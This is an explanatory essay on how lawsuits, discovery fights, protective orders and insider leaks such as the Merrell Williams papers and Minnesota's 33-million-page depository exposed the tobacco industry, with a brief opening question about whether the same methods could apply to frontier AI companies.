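# Lawsuits and forced document disclosure: how they discredited the tobacco industry, and whether they could expose AI companies

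## How a lawsuit forces a company to open its files

Smokers in the United States, joined from 1994 by state governments, sued cigarette manufacturers over the diseases that smoking causes. For forty years the manufacturers won almost every case. Then the states' suits and leaks from insiders made tens of millions of pages of the companies' internal papers public, and the companies settled. Lawyers and campaigners have since used the same methods against oil companies over climate change. Plaintiffs are now suing frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

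Suits of this kind can damage an industry's reputation as well as its finances. Delegitimization is the loss of an industry's standing as a normal, trustworthy participant in business and politics. For example, a university that accepts a grant from a cigarette maker has to justify the decision in a way it would not if the grant came from a carmaker. Tobacco's delegitimization is usually attributed to the concealment gap, the difference between what a company knows about its product's dangers and what it tells the public. The gap may be narrower in AI, where some executives already talk openly about catastrophe.

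On January 4, 1954, after experiments in which cigarette tar gave mice cancer, fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced* quotes lawyers in a later Florida suit, who put the intended audience at 43 million people. The sponsors told readers that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer. They also called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", according to the text that PBS reproduces.

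The year before, Claude Teague, a scientist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed the cancer research and written that clinical studies "tend to confirm the relationship between heavy and prolonged tobacco smoking" and lung cancer. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) quotes the survey from Reynolds's own files. The three were Minnesota's trial lawyers against the industry, so their commentary is partisan, but they give a file number for each company document they quote. The survey shows that a Reynolds scientist had read the evidence and found it persuasive shortly before the industry told smokers otherwise. It doesn't prove a secret discovery, because Teague was summarizing other people's studies.

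Forty years later, on April 14, 1994, seven tobacco executives testified about nicotine before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman. Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* lists their names. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them whether he believed nicotine was not addictive. William Campbell of Philip Morris replied, "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes," according to the transcript reprinted in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath*. Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson also testified. His company's general counsel had written in 1963, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

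The executives' defense rested on the meaning of "addiction." One told the subcommittee that he had a common-sense definition of the word and that he was a smoker, not a drug addict (Los Angeles Times, 1994). That defense is weak for Brown & Williamson, because its own lawyer had used the word in the 1963 memo. Sandefur may never have seen the memo, but a company can have a concealment gap even if no particular officer lied.

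The subcommittee also wanted the companies' internal research. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds refused to hand over anything "proprietary" until members threatened a subpoena. Congress can compel documents, but only when a committee chooses to. Anyone with a viable legal claim can compel them in a similar way through a court.

### From complaint to verdict

A civil suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for money or a court order. The public can read it almost immediately. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, directs readers to PACER, an online system that holds virtually all civil filings except sealed ones. The company has not yet had to open its files, so the plaintiff has to build the complaint from public material, leaks and the injury itself.

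Next, the defendant often moves to dismiss, arguing that the law offers no remedy for what the complaint describes. Chicago-Kent College of Law describes a typical sequence in which the judge must rule for the plaintiff on that motion before the case can continue, though some federal judges let the exchange of evidence start earlier. If the claim fails at this stage, the plaintiff usually gets no documents, however damaging they may be.

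If the claim survives, discovery begins. In this stage, each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, governs discovery in federal court, and most states have modeled their own rules on the federal ones. A party may obtain any nonprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial.

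The main tool is the document request. The plaintiff's lawyers describe a category, such as all research on the effects of nicotine, and the company must search its files and produce what fits. The lawyers can also send the company written questions and take depositions. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that in a deposition, a witness answers a lawyer's questions under oath while a court reporter writes down every word. The lawyers can subpoena outsiders who hold relevant papers. If the company refuses to comply, the judge can order it to do so, hold it in contempt, or treat the disputed facts as established against it.

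The major exception is privilege. A company does not have to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers made for the purpose of legal advice. A related protection covers material that a party prepares for litigation. An opponent can get this material only by showing a substantial need and no other reasonable way to obtain the equivalent, and even then the lawyers' opinions and theories stay protected. The company's lawyers first decide what to withhold. They must describe each withheld item well enough for the other side to contest the claim, without revealing the protected contents, and the judge settles disputes. This gives a company an incentive to send embarrassing research through its legal department and call it legal advice, though a client who uses a lawyer to further a crime or fraud loses the privilege.

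At trial, the evidence is presented in open court. But judges encourage the parties to settle, and very few cases go to trial, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Civil Litigation Process*. Most settlements therefore come when the opposing lawyers have the company's papers but the public has not seen them.

### Why the public seldom sees what the plaintiff sees

Producing a document means giving it to the other side's lawyers. Under the federal rules, the parties do not file most discovery with the court until they use it in the case, so reporters cannot find it in the court file before then. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984) that pretrial depositions and written questions "are not public components of a civil trial". The plaintiff may normally show the documents to anyone unless the court forbids it, usually through a protective order that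 keeps documents produced in discovery from the public.

A party that wants a protective order is supposed to show good cause, meaning that disclosure would cause it embarrassment, oppression or undue expense, or expose a trade secret. Many protective orders are blanket orders, which let the company's lawyers stamp "confidential" on whatever they choose, and the stamp holds until someone challenges it. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) examined the dockets of 2.2 million federal cases from 2005 to 2014. Both sides jointly made about 45% of the requests for protective orders, and judges granted 95% to 97% of those joint requests. More than half of the judges who had considered at least 25 joint requests had never refused one. The researchers read 300 of the granted orders and found that 68% did not mention good cause.

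Plaintiffs agree to protective orders, which keep the documents secret, mostly for speed, because a defendant tends to fight every request for documents unless it has one. The plaintiff's lawyer has a client to compensate and no duty to other people, who may be harmed by the secrecy. Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died when her Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a Georgia highway, and her parents' suit turned up evidence that some people at General Motors had long known of a defective ignition switch. An agreed protective order from 2011 barred the parents from telling anyone. GM recalled some 2.6 million vehicles in 2014, and investigators eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths. A former chief counsel of the federal road-safety regulator said that his agency could have acted sooner with the Meltons' evidence.

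Protective orders can still be justified, as *Seattle Times* shows. A small religious group sued two newspapers for defamation, and the newspapers demanded lists of its donors and members, some of whom had already received threats. Without a protective order, people in that position might give up a valid claim to keep their privacy. The order covered only what the newspapers learned through discovery. They could still print the same facts if they got them elsewhere, which is one reason leaks have mattered so much alongside lawsuits.

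Different law applies once a party attaches a document to a motion, because the document is then a judicial record that the public has a presumptive right to read. To keep it secret, a party needs a sealing order, and most federal appeals courts require a compelling reason and specific findings before a judge may grant one. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the federal rules, received a memo noting that this standard is far stricter than the one for protective orders and that the rules don't state the difference. The committee dropped the subject from its agenda that year, in part because members thought a clarification was unnecessary.

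In *Suggestion for a New Federal Rule of Civil Procedure*, Engstrom (2026) asked the committee to reconsider and sent data showing that judges had granted at least 90% of motions to seal. The researchers read a sample of more than 600 sealing orders by hand. About half cited no legal standard, and the rest most often cited "good cause", which is the wrong standard. About 3% contained a specific factual finding. The orders give so little justification that it is hard to believe the grant rate is high because lawyers ask only when they have good grounds. The data cover federal cases filed between 2005 and 2011, so state courts and recent practice may differ.

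Sealing can lead to deaths in the same way. In Montana in 2000, a mother released the safety on a Remington Model 700 rifle to unload it, and the rifle fired and killed her nine-year-old son, Gus Barber. The sealed file of an earlier Montana lawsuit, over a boy shot through both legs by the same model, contained evidence that Remington had known of the defect for decades.

### Four decades of smokers' suits

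Smokers first sued tobacco companies in the 1950s, and the companies answered that nobody had shown that cigarettes cause cancer. One of these cases, *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, went to trial in 1960, and Reynolds won. The judge later wrote that he was satisfied that the jury had found no proven link between the man's smoking and his cancer. The appeals court affirmed, saying that a manufacturer is not an insurer "against the unknowable".

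Teague's survey was by then seven years old. Ciresi and colleagues think that papers like it would surely have changed the verdict, which seems too strong, since evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in general does not prove that it caused one man's cancer. Still, in 1970 David Hardy, an outside lawyer for the industry, warned Brown & Williamson that if a plaintiff ever got hold of internal admissions, the effect on judge and jury would "undoubtedly be devastating".

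By the 1980s cigarette packs carried government warnings, and the companies began telling juries that everybody knew smoking was dangerous, so anyone who smoked had chosen the risk. They still did not concede that smoking caused disease; as late as 1998 the chief executive of Philip Morris testified that he did not know if anybody had died of it. Addiction was the weak point in the companies' argument. In a 1980 note that plaintiffs of that decade never saw, an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, recorded the lawyers' advice: "We can't defend continued smoking as free choice if the person was 'addicted'."

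Plaintiffs also ran out of money. In 1988 a lawyer for Reynolds explained that the company won its cases by making the other side spend everything it had. Company lawyers resisted even basic requests for documents until a judge ordered them to comply. They took large numbers of depositions, and they obtained confidentiality orders that stopped smokers' lawyers from sharing documents with each other. In *Cipollone v. Liggett*, the best-known case of the decade, the plaintiffs obtained thousands of confidential pages, but in 1993, after ten years, their law firm asked to withdraw from tobacco cases, citing the expense.

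By 1994 Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages in all its litigation, and Philip Morris had produced about 140,000. Outsiders had little idea how much the companies still held. One legal scholar wrote in 1992 that new suits were unlikely to turn up egregious evidence of a cover-up.

In 1994 Mississippi and Minnesota became the first states to sue tobacco companies, seeking to recover what they had spent treating smokers' cancers and heart disease. States bore these expenses because they help fund Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. When a smoker sued, the companies could argue that the smoker had chosen to smoke. A state had made no such choice, and it had to pay for treatment regardless of what the patient had known about the risk.

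The companies replied that the state's loss came only through the smoker's, so any defense that worked against the smoker should also work against the state. This was a serious argument, and federal appeals courts later rejected similar suits by union health funds because the funds' losses were too remote from the companies' conduct. Most states settled before any court made a final ruling on the point. A state could also withstand the drawn-out litigation that ruined small law firms, and it had a reason to want the documents published because its health officials were trying to get people to stop smoking.

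A lawsuit can discredit an industry this way only if several things happen in order. A claim must survive the motion to dismiss, and the company must then produce the important documents. The court must reject privilege claims over the most damaging ones. Someone must get the documents past protective orders and seals, and then journalists, regulators, legislators or later plaintiffs must use them. Lartigue's lawyers never obtained the documents, and the Meltons had theirs but could not publish them.

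## The insiders who leaked tobacco documents

The first large batch of secret tobacco papers reached the public through Merrell Williams, a clerk whom Brown & Williamson's lawyers had hired to sort them. Williams had a doctorate in drama and was working as a handyman and raking leaves when Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, Kentucky's largest law firm, hired him in 1988 at $9 an hour. The firm was defending the company against smokers' suits and preparing for discovery. Cummings and Pollay write in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* that Williams and his colleagues were to search millions of pages for those that could hurt the company in court.

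According to Pringle's *Stealing the Truth* (1996), Williams carried documents out at lunchtime inside an old back brace, with a packet of crisps to cover the rustling as he passed the guard, and then copied them. In 1990 he offered the copies to Richard Daynard, a law professor sympathetic to the smokers' lawsuits, and to a well-known journalist. Both turned him down, and Daynard told him he would go to jail.

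The firm laid Williams off in 1992, and the next year he had heart surgery, which he blamed on smoking and on the stress of what he had read. His lawyer planned for him to return the papers, sue over his health, and demand the same papers back through discovery, unless the company settled for $2.5 million. The firm and Brown & Williamson sued first. A Kentucky judge ordered Williams to give everything back and barred him from discussing the contents, even with his own lawyer. He returned some boxes but kept copies.

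The company called him a thief who wanted money. The settlement demand supports that, but he had tried to give the papers away three years earlier, when nobody was offering to pay for them.

In 1994 Williams moved to Mississippi and gave a set of the documents to Richard Scruggs, a lawyer who had grown rich on asbestos cases and was preparing to sue the tobacco industry. Scruggs and the state's attorney general, Mike Moore, flew copies to Henry Waxman in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013). The first newspaper story appeared on May 7, 1994, about three weeks after the seven executives testified before Waxman's subcommittee.

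The papers included the 1963 memo on "selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Its author, the company's general counsel Addison Yeaman, also proposed that the industry admit a possible link with cancer so it could work openly with health groups to remove the harmful substances. He knew the admission might hurt in court, and the industry didn't take his advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994) quoted a company scientist who reported in 1965 that animal tests had found smoke "weakly carcinogenic". Other papers used the code word "zephyr" for cancer.

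Brown & Williamson subpoenaed reporters and two members of Congress, Waxman and Ron Wyden, demanding to inspect the papers. In *Maddox v. Williams*, a federal judge, Greene (1994), threw out the subpoenas against the congressmen because the Constitution protects members from being questioned outside Congress about their legislative work. He added that the papers might be a whistleblower's evidence, and that if courts simply accepted the label "stolen goods", any company could hide proof of a danger by suing over how the proof got out.

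The appeals court agreed with the result but distanced itself from his remarks. Judge Silberman (1995), in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp., Appellant, v. Merrell Williams, et al., Appellees*, assumed that the papers were stolen and privileged, and said that nobody should want to encourage people to steal documents for Congress. The company lost partly because it could not explain why it needed copies of papers whose originals it still had. Silberman left open whether Congress could refuse to return stolen papers to an owner with a better reason for wanting them back.

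### The box from "Mr. Butts"

On May 12, 1994, a box of about 4,000 pages arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and a prominent critic of the industry. The sender called himself "Mr. Butts", after a cigarette character in the comic strip *Doonesbury*. Glantz's office was too small for the box and the reporters who wanted to see it, so he gave it to the university library. The library could admit only one reader at a time, so its staff decided to scan the pages for a CD-ROM and later for the web. In *the cigarette papers*, Weiner (1996) tells the story from interviews with those involved, who insisted that they had acted for practical reasons, without a legal strategy.

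In January 1995, Brown & Williamson learned where the papers were when a plaintiffs' lawyer in Mississippi tried to use them in court. He argued that he didn't need discovery because anybody could read them in San Francisco. The company's lawyers came to the library and demanded the papers, an end to public access and a list of everyone who had seen them. The library refused. Private investigators then stood in the lobby and watched readers through the glass wall of the reading room. The company sued, a court temporarily barred the university from publishing the papers, and the campus police held them for safekeeping.

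The company argued that it was recovering stolen property, but Williams had taken only copies, so nothing was missing from its files. It really wanted to stop the university from publishing information. American courts have been very reluctant to forbid publication in advance since the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War. The university's lawyer thought the planned CD-ROM and website made the parallel much clearer, and his defense would have been weaker if the box had stayed on Glantz's floor.

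The trial court refused in May 1995 to issue a lasting order against the university. On June 29 the California Supreme Court declined to extend the temporary one, and the library began to put the papers online within a day. Weiner treats this as a decisive victory for free speech, but the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *School wins right to display controversial tobacco documents* (1995) reports that the court gave no reasons and did not rule on the merits of the company's appeal. This hardly mattered in practice, since no later ruling could have recalled pages that people around the world had downloaded. Users requested more than 52,000 documents in the first five weeks, and the collection later grew into the main public archive of tobacco papers.

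A company spokesman complained that anybody could now steal documents and "launder them" through the university's library. Weiner, who was on the university's side, conceded that this was hard to argue with.

Few people would read thousands of scanned memos, so the published analyses mattered a great deal. Glantz and his colleagues sent five articles to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which used eight reviewers instead of the usual three. The association's lawyers warned of retaliation, but its trustees backed publication and signed an editorial urging medical schools to refuse tobacco money. The association had taken $18 million from the industry for research after 1964, so this was a sharp change and an early sign of the industry's later loss of legitimacy.

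The lead article, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (Glantz, Barnes, Bero and colleagues, 1995), argued that if the company had truly doubted that smoking was harmful and addictive, its lawyers would have had no reason to steer scientists away from certain research. This doesn't quite follow, because a company that was merely unsure would also have had reason to avoid studies that a plaintiff could quote. The argument is much stronger when combined with Yeaman's memo, which expressed no doubt about addiction.

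More than two dozen publishers turned down the book that Glantz and four colleagues wrote from the papers. An editor at the New Press said ten lawyers in a row had told her that Brown & Williamson would sue with or without grounds, and that the cost alone could put the press out of business. Some publishers said they rejected the book only because they doubted it would sell. The University of California Press published *The Cigarette Papers* in 1996, counting on the court victory and the university's lawyers.

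### Scientists who had promised not to talk

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, hired Victor DeNoble in 1980 to look for a nicotine substitute that would act on the brain without straining the heart. He and a colleague, Paul Mele, fitted rats with tubes so that pressing a lever delivered nicotine into the bloodstream. The rats kept pressing it, a standard sign that a drug is reinforcing. In 1983 the company made the two men withdraw a paper on these results from a scientific journal, and in 1984 it closed their laboratory.

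Confidentiality agreements kept the scientists quiet for a decade. At the hearing of April 14, 1994, members of Waxman's subcommittee pressed William Campbell of Philip Morris to release them from the agreements, and he agreed. They testified two weeks later. Philip Morris correctly answered that the rats had shown no withdrawal symptoms when the nicotine stopped, a finding reported in the unpublished paper. DeNoble's work therefore left open whether nicotine was addictive in every sense of the word, but it did show that the company had stopped its own scientists from publishing evidence on the question.

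Jeffrey Wigand was still bound by a confidentiality agreement when he spoke to the press about Brown & Williamson. He had been the company's head of research, at $300,000 a year, until it fired him in 1993. According to Reason's *Tobacco Row* (1996), he then signed what his lawyer called "a Draconian confidentiality agreement" in return for his severance pay and health benefits. In an August 1995 interview with the CBS program *60 Minutes*, he accused the company of using a pipe tobacco additive that caused cancer in laboratory animals, and of dropping plans for a safer cigarette.

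CBS's general counsel ordered *60 Minutes* to drop the story before its producer, Lowell Bergman, had finished checking it. According to the American Journalism Review, she feared a claim of "tortious interference", meaning that CBS had wrongfully induced Wigand to break his contract. Plaintiffs had rarely tried this against news organizations. It worried CBS because the claim was about the broken contract, so proving that Wigand had told the truth might not have been enough. In November the program broadcast a version without the interview. Bergman told the Los Angeles Times (*‘60 Minutes’ Strikes a Match but Blows It Out*) that they had cut "the part of the story that wasn't already on the public record".

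Brown & Williamson sued Wigand on November 21 for theft, fraud and breach of contract, and a Kentucky court barred him from revealing what the company called trade secrets. A Mississippi court ordered him to testify in that state's suit against the industry. He gave his deposition there at the end of November while the Kentucky order was still in force, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (1995). He therefore risked punishment in Kentucky for obeying the Mississippi court. The Mississippi judge sealed the testimony.

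The deposition stayed sealed for about two months, until the *Wall Street Journal* obtained and published it in January 1996. In it, Wigand accused Thomas Sandefur, Brown & Williamson's former chief executive, of lying to Congress about nicotine. CBS broadcast the interview on February 4, once its main charges were public. Nobody established in court who had leaked the deposition. Mississippi's attorney general suspected John Scanlon, a publicist working for the company, according to PR News' *MISSISSIPPI ATTORNEY GENERAL SEEKS DEPOSITION FROM NEW YORK PR*.

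Scanlon had been giving reporters a dossier of several hundred pages called "The Misconduct of Jeffrey S. Wigand Available in the Public Record". Detectives had visited Wigand's first wife and tried to find his daughter, and company lawyers had subpoenaed his personnel file from the school where he now taught. The *Journal* examined the accusations and found "scant evidence" for them. One man quoted in Time's *Tobacco Blues* thought the company could cope with one or two defectors, and that it meant the dossier as a signal to others.

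### Liggett breaks ranks

In March 1996 Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, broke with the rest of the industry and settled with five states and with lawyers for a national class of smokers. No cigarette maker had settled a suit over smoking and health before. Bennett LeBow, the financier who controlled Liggett, was then trying to win control of RJR Nabisco, the parent of R.J. Reynolds. He could offer its shareholders a cheap way out of the lawsuits, so conscience was hardly the only motive for the settlement.

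Liggett's second settlement, with 22 states in March 1997, did more to expose the industry. The company acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive. It promised the states a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years and agreed to hand over internal papers, including records of meetings between its lawyers and its competitors' lawyers.

The other companies said that Liggett had no right to release these records. Defendants in the same suits may pool their legal work without losing attorney-client privilege, and ordinarily one of them cannot waive the privilege for the rest. The competitors quickly got a North Carolina court order against the release. Liggett delivered the disputed papers to judges under seal, so the public could not read them immediately. But the states' lawyers now had a cooperating defendant, and judges could examine the joint papers for signs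 of fraud.

### Leaks compared with discovery

The box Glantz received held about three times as many pages as Brown & Williamson had handed over in all its litigation up to then, and newspapers were already printing extracts from Williams's papers when it arrived. Nobody had to survive a motion to dismiss or argue over relevance to get them. A protective order would not have stopped Glantz, because his copies came in the mail. Mulderig, who attacks the rulings that stripped tobacco companies of privilege in *Tobacco cases may be only the tip of the iceberg*, complains that the papers reached activists before the company could get an order.

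Leaks also helped lawyers get more documents, because it's hard to request a document, or to contest a claim of privilege over it, without some idea of what it contains. After the leak, plaintiffs in several cases challenged the privilege claimed over some of Williams's papers and over related records of research that lawyers had directed. In Florida, a special master appointed by the judge reviewed 13 disputed documents and found that eight fell under the crime-fraud exception, and the state's lawyers got those eight. In August 1996 a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to a man who had developed lung cancer after smoking for 43 years. Pringle considers the leaked papers crucial to that verdict.

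Even after the documents were published, each judge had to decide whether a jury could see them, and Silberman's ruling left Brown & Williamson free to keep claiming privilege. Their authenticity could also have been challenged, since Glantz had only photocopies from an anonymous sender, but the company removed that doubt by demanding the documents back as its property.

The company's better objection was that Williams had picked out the worst papers and given a distorted picture. He had certainly been selective, and his job had been to look for damaging material. But Brown & Williamson held the originals and could have published whatever context it thought was missing. In May 1994 it released some studies that it said showed nicotine was not addictive, though its general counsel had written that it was.

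Leaking was also dangerous, and the people who helped the leakers gave the company new grounds to attack them. Scruggs bought Williams a house and a 30-foot sailboat and paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year. Both men denied that this was payment for the papers, but a company lawyer asked Williams under oath why anyone would pay him "to do nothing". No prosecutor ever charged Williams, and the company eventually dropped its suit. Scruggs was also Wigand's attorney while leading Mississippi's case, and as late as 1999 Brown & Williamson wanted to question Wigand about money from another plaintiffs' lawyer, The Clarion-Ledger (1999) reported. Payments like these don't make a 1963 memo any less genuine, but they do more harm to a witness like Wigand, whose evidence depends on a jury believing him.

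Williams could copy only documents he handled at work. The papers he copied came mostly from Brown & Williamson and its British parent, BAT, and made up a few thousand of the industry's tens of millions of pages. Proving that the manufacturers had acted together would require files from Philip Morris and Reynolds, which no insider had copied on a similar scale.

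## How Minnesota obtained 33 million pages

Minnesota's lawyers designed their lawsuit around getting the companies' documents. Around 1988 Michael Ciresi and Roberta Walburn, two lawyers at a Minneapolis firm, finished a long run of cases over contraceptive devices and began looking for a harder opponent. Walburn, a former newspaper reporter, spent much of the next five years reading the court papers of old tobacco cases. In an oral history interview, the Minnesota Historical Society's *Transcript—Roberta Walburn* (2023), she recalled that smokers' lawyers would ask for documents, the companies would object, and then the trail in the court papers would end. Her interview and the article by Ciresi and colleagues are equally partisan, but they are the fullest accounts of the case.

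Walburn and Ciresi decided that individual smokers were the wrong plaintiffs. They compared the laws of all 50 states, found Minnesota's as good as any for their purpose, and proposed a state lawsuit to the office of its attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, where some of the lawyers already worked on tobacco control. They found their second client, the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, by chance when its lawyer phoned to ask which mass injury cases were coming and Walburn suggested tobacco. The firm would earn 25% of whatever the state recovered and nothing if it lost, and some of the partners thought the case was hopeless.

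### Claims that reached the whole company

Humphrey and Blue Cross sued in August 1994. They accused the companies of conspiring for forty years to hide the dangers of smoking, manipulating nicotine to keep smokers hooked, and marketing cigarettes to teenagers. They sought to recover the cost of treating sick smokers and alleged that the companies had violated the state's consumer protection and antitrust laws.

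The plaintiffs' choice of claims determined which documents counted as relevant in discovery. When a single smoker sues over a cancer, a company can argue that most of its files are irrelevant. A consumer fraud claim depends on what a company knew and what it told buyers, so the plaintiffs could ask for decades of research and marketing files. Antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competitors, so the companies' dealings with one another were relevant too.

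One example is a Reynolds laboratory called the "mouse house", where scientists exposed animals to smoke. Reynolds opened it in 1967, closed it abruptly in 1970 and fired 26 scientists. The company gave business reasons. But according to a memo in the files of BAT, Brown & Williamson's British parent, the heads of the American companies had a "tacit agreement" not to do biological research in-house, and Philip Morris's president had complained to his counterpart at Reynolds. The memo was an outsider's account, so it was not conclusive, but in an antitrust case it was evidence of the alleged conspiracy rather than the background it would have been in a smoker's suit.

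### The indexes

The companies first offered Minnesota only the documents they had already produced in other lawsuits. Many observers thought this would be enough, especially after the Williams leak. Walburn and her colleagues refused the offer and requested documents in about 100 categories. The companies responded with many objections and no documents. Their lawyers said they did not understand terms such as "smoking and health", "addictive" and "document destruction policies".

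At meetings to settle these objections, Walburn and one colleague often faced two dozen or more tobacco lawyers. Philip Morris told the court that it was spending $1.2 million a week on tobacco litigation. Minnesota had a core team of about ten lawyers. Each month they took the ten or so most important disputes to a hearing before the trial judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, though Walburn thought they could have brought a hundred.

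Their best idea came from asking what they would have done in the companies' place. They reasoned that an industry that had faced lawsuits since 1954 would surely have catalogued its papers, and they knew from Williams's old job that Brown & Williamson had people sorting them. In March 1995 Fitzpatrick ordered each side to produce any index it already had. Philip Morris's lead lawyer told Walburn that there were none. She phoned him every week for a couple of months, because she couldn't go to a judge on a suspicion alone that an opponent was lying. When she asked again at a small meeting, she noticed a lawyer in the second row smirking. He explained, "we don't have indexes, we have databases."

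In July the judge ordered the companies to hand over any index they had already prepared, or to show it to him privately if it contained their lawyers' opinions. According to Walburn, the companies then told the judge that the indexes were too voluminous even for him to review privately. Reynolds alone had spent $90 million on indexing.

The companies also had a serious legal objection, because their lawyers had built the indexes to defend the smokers' suits of the 1980s, which made them material prepared for litigation. The companies argued that handing them over would amount to sharing internal legal documents with the other side, according to Minnesota Public Radio's *Minnesota gets tobacco document guide* (1996). This is a good argument when a lawyer has picked out a few dozen papers, because the selection shows what worries him, but it is much weaker when the list covers millions. The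 trial court reasoned that "the sheer number of documents" protected the lawyers' thinking, according to a later opinion of the Minnesota Court of Appeals.

After examining samples, Fitzpatrick ordered the companies in November 1995 to produce only basic facts from their indexes about each document, such as its number, date, author, recipients and exact title. They could black out the rest, including any title that a lawyer had inferred. He also found that Minnesota's need for the indexes outweighed the protection for litigation material. At the time he expected about nine million pages, which would have taken five lawyers nine years to read at a page a minute, twelve hours a day, five days a week.

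The companies appealed to two Minnesota courts and then to the U.S. Supreme Court, which turned them away on May 28, 1996. The dispute had lasted sixteen months and taken eight orders from Fitzpatrick.

With the indexes, Walburn's team could look up what a particular scientist had written, who had received copies and what else the company had produced around the same date. They then requested that scientist's complete files. Requests about marketing to children had brought in little because, according to Walburn, the companies called underage smokers "young adults". The team learned the term from the indexes and asked for documents about young adults.

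The judge had also made the companies compile a new index of everything they produced in the case. It was much less useful than their older indexes. Weigum and Ravnitzky (1999), in *Filtered or Unfiltered Information*, found that many of its titles were blank, vague or wrong. The companies had built the older indexes for their own use and had little reason to make a good one for their opponents.

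### Two warehouses

Before the suit, Walburn visited Marc Edell, who had led the smokers' side in *Cipollone*. Edell had read the documents in the defense lawyers' offices, about four boxes at a time, and couldn't tell whether he had already seen the papers they brought out. He advised her to get a depository, a store of documents run by a third party.

Fitzpatrick ordered a document depository in July 1995, and it opened in Minneapolis that November. A second, in Guildford, England, held BAT's papers. Weigum and Ravnitzky count 26 million pages in Minneapolis and 7 million in Guildford, or 33 million in all, while Ciresi and colleagues put the total at about 35 million. Brown & Williamson, which had handed over little before 1994, now produced more than four million pages, and Philip Morris produced more than six million. BAT in England, which had never produced any before, turned over several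 million.

The companies delivered the papers in no useful order, often with attachments missing, and mixed in thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. About six lawyers, all but one partners, went to the Minneapolis depository every day and read page by page. On Friday afternoons, each could pay a dollar to enter a document in a contest for the best find of the week. By arguing over the winner, they learned what the others were finding.

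The team copied only 1% to 2% of the pages. This "Minnesota Select Set" came to about 380,000 pages, according to the CDC's *About the Minnesota Select Set*. Lawyers for other states asked for copies instead of searching the warehouses themselves. That saved them years of work, but it made their picture of the industry depend on what a few people in Minneapolis had chosen.

A protective order kept the public out of the depositories during the case. But documents that lawyers attached to motions became public, and Walburn often had to attach one to show the judge why she needed more. Reporters in Minnesota and Los Angeles began reading the motions and writing about the documents.

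### Files kept abroad and files never produced

Philip Morris did some of its most important health research through INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne, Germany. A senior officer described Cologne as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". Minnesota's lawyers also found a handwritten note in the files of Thomas Osdene, a former research director. It began "Ship all documents to Cologne", and further down he promised that if anyone sent important papers to his home, "I will act on them and destroy." Osdene invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination when the lawyers questioned him about it.

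Philip Morris argued that it did not have to produce its affiliates' files because the affiliates were not defendants. Courts generally require a party to produce the documents it controls, wherever they are. Massachusetts's highest court had ruled in 1996 that a company must produce papers held by its parent or by subsidiaries in the same chain of full ownership, because otherwise companies could hide information by scattering it among related firms. Fitzpatrick cited that ruling in March 1997 and ordered Philip Morris to search its affiliates' files, calling its failure to do so "an egregious attempt to hide information".

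American Tobacco, which Brown & Williamson had bought in 1995, held out longer. Its papers were spread among a predecessor company, former affiliates and its law firm. In May 1997 Fitzpatrick ordered it to produce them, but it never fully complied. In December he fined American and Brown & Williamson $100,000 and rejected their privilege claims over some of the documents. He added a $400,000 fine on the day the case settled.

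These fines were tiny compared with what the companies were spending on lawyers. On May 6, 1998, the judge imposed a much worse penalty, telling the jurors they could assume the missing research "would have been unfavorable" to the two companies, including American, which had kept its files closed.

The companies also appealed repeatedly before there was any judgment. A party usually has to wait until the end of a case to appeal, but it can ask a higher court to step in early if a ruling is plainly beyond the judge's power. Higher courts upheld all 18 of the decisions that the industry appealed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion*. This doesn't show that they endorsed every decision, since a court can refuse to intervene early without agreeing with the ruling. In the last big dispute, which concerned 39,000 documents that the companies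 claimed were privileged, the Minnesota Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether Fitzpatrick's procedure was proper. But the refusals let him keep enforcing his orders, and the companies had to hand over documents.

### What the jury saw

By the time of the trial, three other states had settled. Scruggs had flown up from Mississippi to urge Humphrey to settle too, and Walburn remembers Scruggs's side making fun of her document work. Humphrey refused to settle until the documents were public. The trial opened on January 20, 1998, and the jury heard about 40 witnesses over more than three months. The Los Angeles Times reported that the jury was shown about 3,000 documents. Weigum and Ravnitzky say that fewer than 1,000 from the Select Set became exhibits.

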